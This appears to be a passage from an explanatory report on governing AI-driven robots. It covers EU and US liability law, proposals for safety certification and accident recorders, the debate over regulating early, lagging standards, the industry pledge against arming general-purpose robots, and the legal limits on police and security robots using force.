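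For products sold after 9 December 2026, a new EU liability directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable if it fails to supply a safety update. This should help people injured by a robot whose hardware was sound. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

### American law

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for workplace robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to protect workers from recognized hazards, and other rules cover machine guards and cutting off power during repairs. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) attributes the detailed robot standards to the industry's association. Inspectors can use such standards as evidence that an employer should have known about a danger. The maximum fine for a serious violation was 16,550 dollars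 in 2025, which is less than many companies pay for a single robot.

Lawsuits can cost much more. In 1979 a robot in a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. A jury later ordered the robot's manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. American workers usually can't sue their employers over injuries at work, because an insurance scheme compensates them instead, but they can sue whoever made the machine.

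People who sue a manufacturer after being injured by a robot generally have to show that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning. This is fairly straightforward if a guard was missing, but much harder if the robot misunderstood an instruction once and nobody can reproduce the mistake, or if the owner trained the model further after buying the robot. Liability applies only after somebody has been hurt, though the prospect of paying damages gives manufacturers a reason to be careful.

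### What Perlo and colleagues would add

Perlo and colleagues compared American, British and EU policy in 2025 and found that existing rules were strongest on physical harm and privacy. Even in those areas, none of the three had a certification process suited to robots that move freely between homes, shops and schools. Laboratories that test locks and materials are not equipped to judge an AI model. In the United States, a proposed federal programme would make developers of self-driving cars disclose how they train and supervise the cars, but it is unclear which agency would require this for other robots. British law gives a role to the company responsible for a self-driving car but has no equivalent for robot carers.

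Perlo and colleagues also found few reliable tests of whether such robots are safe, and vague rules on monitoring them after sale. For instance, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep records of safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. A manufacturer that kept its records for a year would satisfy both, though the paper describes the rules as contradictory. The Machinery Regulation's requirement that people be able to correct a machine "at all times" is a harder problem, because it could mean taking control within a second or sending a software update the following week.

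European data protection law has a similar problem. It gives people a right to human review of important decisions made by software alone. A shopper who is refused a loan can wait for that review, but it would come too late to protect a shopper whom a security robot has pinned against a wall.

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require robots to pass safety tests before anyone uses them in public. The manufacturer would publish how it trained the model, how the robot performed in tests and where it is meant to work, and the law could confine the robot to those places. A toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. Robots would also carry a "black box" that records what their sensors detected in the minutes before an accident and, if possible, how the software reached its decision. Perlo and colleagues admit that these recordings would create a new privacy risk.

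They also want the law to specify in advance who is responsible for an accident. A manufacturer might be liable if it had not trained the robot enough for its surroundings or had held back a safety update. Governments could ban robots altogether where a person would have no chance to appeal to a human.

Frequent updates would make certification difficult. If a company changed its model every month and testing took six months, the certificate would always describe an old version. One solution would be to certify the robot's separate safety controller thoroughly and let the company change the model as long as the robot passed a fixed set of tests after each update. Those tests would have to include situations like the hot water and the hand, because the controller can't recognize them.

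### The case for waiting

Companies have good arguments against regulating such robots too early. A video of a humanoid injuring a child could ruin its manufacturer, so the company already has a reason to prevent accidents. Perlo and colleagues compare this with Apple, which advertises privacy as a reason to buy its phones. Delay can also leave people doing jobs that injure them when a robot could have taken over. Prather and Keller warn against blocking humanoids entirely for lack of dedicated standards, because engineers need experience using them around people.

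Early rules can also prescribe the wrong design. A legislator who knew only factory arms might sensibly have required every stop button to cut the power at once, which would make a walking robot more dangerous. The EU accepted part of the industry's case in 2026, when it delayed the AI Act's duties, citing late standards and an unexpectedly heavy burden on companies.

The objection to the market argument is that the people in danger are often not the customers. A restaurant might buy a cheaper delivery robot even if it is more likely to knock over pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase. Perlo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to put selling quickly ahead of safety. Common tests also help careful manufacturers, who otherwise can't easily prove that their robots are safer than their rivals'.

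Governments can regulate early without prescribing a design. They could require companies to report accidents and near misses, limit new kinds of robot to closed workplaces at first, and specify what a robot's stop function must achieve while leaving the method to the company. The industry's case against early regulation is strongest in factories, where existing rules work fairly well and employers can train workers, and much weaker on public pavements.

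### How far the rules lag behind

Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged robot Spot to businesses in 2020. If ISO finishes the standard for balancing robots on time, it will be published about eight years after Spot went on sale. Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that such delays could matter more than any single danger, because a government that notices a problem late will also respond late.

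Liu, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, is mostly concerned with how robots affect work. Governments are slow to notice these effects, their institutions are slow to react, and help is slow to reach the workers who lose out. In a warehouse, for example, robots may take over moving goods while people still pack them. Everyone keeps a job, so unemployment figures don't change, but hours and wages may fall.

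Liu proposes that large companies report which robots they use, which tasks the robots have taken over and how working hours have changed. Crossing certain thresholds would trigger a review, for example if robot operating hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 percent. A small firm that went from two robots to three and from nine workers to eight would cross both thresholds, but a large company that doubled its fleet and cut workers' hours by 9 percent would not. Liu says that the numbers are only illustrative and that small deployments should face lighter requirements.

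The data behind Liu's argument are thin, as he acknowledges. Factories worldwide had 177 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure mostly counts conventional machines and doesn't show which tasks they took over. There is hardly any direct evidence on how fast robots with general AI models are spreading. Liu also doesn't measure the governance lag in any industry or country. He makes a good case for collecting better data but doesn't establish that the lag is the biggest risk. If humanoids spread as slowly as Foundation's have so far, regulators may have time to catch up.

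### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to look for technical ways to prevent misuse. The letter did not object to weapons governments already used, and it included no penalties or inspections.

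The pledge never covered the companies most interested in armed robots. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, did not sign. A year earlier, it had shown one of its robots carrying another company's rifle at an army trade fair. Foundation did not exist in 2022, and its plans for the Phantom are the opposite of what the signers promised.

The signatories appear to have kept their promise not to mount weapons on their robots, but they haven't been able to stop customers from doing so. In 2023, American marines fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that was reportedly a Unitree model. In 2024, Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle on a similar-looking robot during an exercise in Cambodia, and an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for less than $10,000. Unitree says it does not sell to the Chinese armed forces, but anyone can buy its robots from a shop or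 reseller.

A manufacturer could refuse repairs or updates to a customer who armed its robot. It could also lock the robot remotely, but that would bring back the problems of remote control by suppliers. Boston Dynamics supported a 2023 Massachusetts bill that would have banned the sale and use of armed robots, with exceptions for the armed forces and their contractors. Such a ban would also bind buyers and companies that never signed the letter.

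### Police and security robots

An armed police robot comes under neither the law of war nor most product safety law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances, so a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would probably not cover police robots. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a precedent for this by banning tear gas as a method of warfare but letting police use it at home. The EU's AI Act does cover the police, and restricts live facial recognition in public places, but it was not written to set rules for when a robot may shoot.

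In the United States, the Constitution permits police to use deadly force only when it is reasonable, usually because a life is in danger. Officers often justify a shooting by citing the threat to themselves. A robot's operator may be safe in a van, so the operator would have to show that the suspect threatened someone else. When police in Dallas used a robot to kill a gunman in 2016, they could cite the five officers he had already shot dead.

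California requires local politicians to approve their police department's military-style equipment. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let police use robots carrying explosives to kill people in extreme cases, with a senior officer's approval. It reversed the decision a week later, after protests. Local approval can therefore work as a safeguard, but each city may decide differently. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban less lethal ones such as tasers.

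Police also use unarmed robots to avoid violence. In 2024 a gunman in Massachusetts shot a police robot dog that officers had sent into a house ahead of them. Officers have less reason to shoot when a robot can wait behind a door for an hour. This supports buying robots, though hardly arming them.

Companies face fewer specific rules. US federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon without permission from the aviation authority, but no equivalent federal ban covers ground robots. In June 2022 the taser manufacturer Axon announced plans for drones that could stun attackers in schools. Its ethics board had no power to stop the project, but Axon paused it within days, after nine board members resigned.

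Private guards generally have no more right to use force than other citizens, and a company doesn't gain any additional right by using a robot. In 1971 the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone entering a bedroom in their empty farmhouse. The court held that owners may not use deadly force merely to protect property, even against a burglar. A company whose armed autonomous robot shot a burglar in an empty warehouse would probably also be liable, no matter how well the robot could tell burglars from cleaners.
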